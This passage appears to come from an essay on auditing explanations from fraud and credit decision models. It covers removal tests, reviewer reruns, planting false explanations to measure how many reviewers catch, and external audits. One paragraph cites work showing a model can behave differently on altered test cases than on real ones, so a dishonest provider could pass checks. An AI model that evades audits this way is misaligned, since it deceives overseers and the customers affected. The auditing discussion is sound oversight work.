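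Keeping only the cited codes left the label unchanged in 95.64% of cases. Removing those codes changed the label in 73.15% of cases overall, but in 95.27% of critical cases and only 44.19% of normal ones. A message probably looks normal mainly because it contains nothing alarming, and there is no code to cite for the absence of alarming content.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. For these rates to average 73.15%, about 57% of the tested labels must have been critical. If only 5% were critical, the same rates would average 47%. The 95.27% rate is the relevant one for an analyst who sees only alerts, while the much lower rate for normal messages is relevant to someone checking whether the system wrongly dismissed an attack.

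Kong and colleagues call the records audit signals rather than full explanations for people, and no analysts took part.

Passing both tests shows only that the cited inputs made a difference. The Achmea rule about illnesses shorter than 50 years could pass because the length field did affect the score, but the fraud experts would not realise that the rule detected missing data. The fraud model that gives new devices too much weight would also pass, because a new device does raise its scores. A dishonest provider might pass with a false explanation. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can behave differently on altered cases than on real ones, so the tests should use realistic changes that the provider can't easily recognise.

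### Letting the reviewer rerun the model

Reviewers could do some of this testing themselves if they could change an input and see the new output. Deleting the default would show the postal bank's reviewer that the reason on her screen for the refusal was wrong or incomplete, though not what the real reason was.

Rerunning a model can also reveal what an accurate explanation leaves out. In the FCA's experiment, many people failed to notice that the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. If they could have changed the income to £20,000 and seen the same risk score, the omission would have been obvious. The tool is less useful for judging whether a model gives an input too much weight. An analyst who removes the new device can see how far the score falls, but not how far it should fall.

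Reviewers should test a suggested change rather than trust a written claim about its effect. For each case, GPT-4o suggested one edit that was supposed to change the label. When Kong and colleagues made the edits, only 23.43% changed it, so a claim such as "this alert would have been normal with a different command" would usually have been false.

Changing each of six displayed inputs on its own takes six runs, and changing every pair takes another 15. At the median of 0.91 seconds per run that Kong and colleagues report for their system, all 21 would take about 19 seconds and cost at most three cents. The software could finish them before the analyst opened the case and add a line such as "still refused without the default". This would give the postal bank's reviewer an on-screen cue, which she has not had before.

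The experiments so far give only indirect evidence about how reviewers would use such a tool. Of the six law students who could query the explanation of the bail model, only one trusted the model. But the people who edited hotel reviews saw the model's response to every edit and still predicted its answers only slightly better than chance. Reruns may help a reviewer check one stated reason without teaching them much about the model. They are also a security risk in fraud work, because an employee who can see which changes lower a score could tell a thief how to avoid detection.

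### Planting false explanations in the queue

A bank can test any of these changes by planting explanations known to be false among reviewers' ordinary cases and counting how many they catch. Reviewers need a way to flag an explanation separately from the decision. To measure false alarms, the bank also needs to include explanations that its engineers have tested and found sound.

The two rates would let the bank estimate how many of its real explanations are misleading. If a reviewer flags *F* of *N* ordinary cases, with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the number of misleading explanations *m* is roughly

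$$m = \frac{F - fN}{h - f}$$

Anna flagged 125 of 1,000 cases. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this gives an estimate of (125 − 100) / 0.5 = 50 misleading explanations. If her false-alarm rate were 12%, the estimate would fall to about 10. To measure a 10% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the bank would need her to review about 860 sound explanations. Measuring her hit rate to within ten points would take about 90 planted misleading explanations. One analyst might need months to review that many, but the bank could measure a whole team's average much sooner.

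The planted explanations also have to resemble the ones that go wrong in practice. Analysts would quickly notice an explanation based on the number of cents in a price, so the bank would be testing them on a task they rarely face. A more realistic false explanation would replace the model's main reason with another fact from the same file. Reviewers won't be able to spot some of these from the screen, so a low detection rate would be a useful warning of a problem with the screen, not a reason to blame the reviewer.

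Planting false explanations in live cases could hurt customers. In their admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to show officers a score chosen to be less favourable than the one an applicant would otherwise have received, so they chose randomly between two equally defensible models. A bank could avoid harming customers by planting the false explanations in copies of closed cases, provided reviewers can't tell the copies from new cases.

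The studies of fraud teams at the merchant, Rabobank, Achmea and OCBC don't describe any programme of planted cases. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends auditing samples of decision logs, which is easier to arrange, but an ordinary log doesn't show which explanations were false. Planted cases would also give reviewers the incentive they lack, because they could earn credit for finding a false reason even when the decision was right.

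### Giving the job to an auditor

An auditor with access to the model can run the removal and retention tests without a caseworker, using hundreds of cases to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single file. At the postal bank, the auditor could delete the default from all 29 refused applications that have one and find that the model still refuses every applicant. Changing the addresses would then reverse all 30 refusals.

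Such tests are also informative when every explanation passes. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen explanations and all of them pass, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its explanations would fail. At 0.91 seconds per run, two runs for each explanation take about nine minutes. If a reviewer approves the same 300 explanations, the bank can't draw that conclusion without knowing her hit rate. The auditor's conclusion is limited to what the test can detect, which doesn't include cases where readers misunderstand a reason that did matter.

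The auditor needs more than a file of past decisions, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that such a file may contain almost no cases on which to test an explanation. A provider might refuse access to protect its trade secrets, and an auditor who depends on the provider for work has a reason to be less thorough. A readable model is much easier to audit because the auditor can follow its rule by hand.

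Case reviewers would still be needed, because an auditor testing hundreds of payments won't know that one of them is for a sister's birthday present, and the cardholder needs an answer that day. Reviewers could concentrate on facts about the customer and send suspicious explanations to someone who can test them.

The audit has to be repeated whenever the model changes. The two admissions models used the same inputs and method and were trained on only slightly different historical data, yet they put most applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month can't assume that an explanation method that passed the audit in January still describes the model in February.
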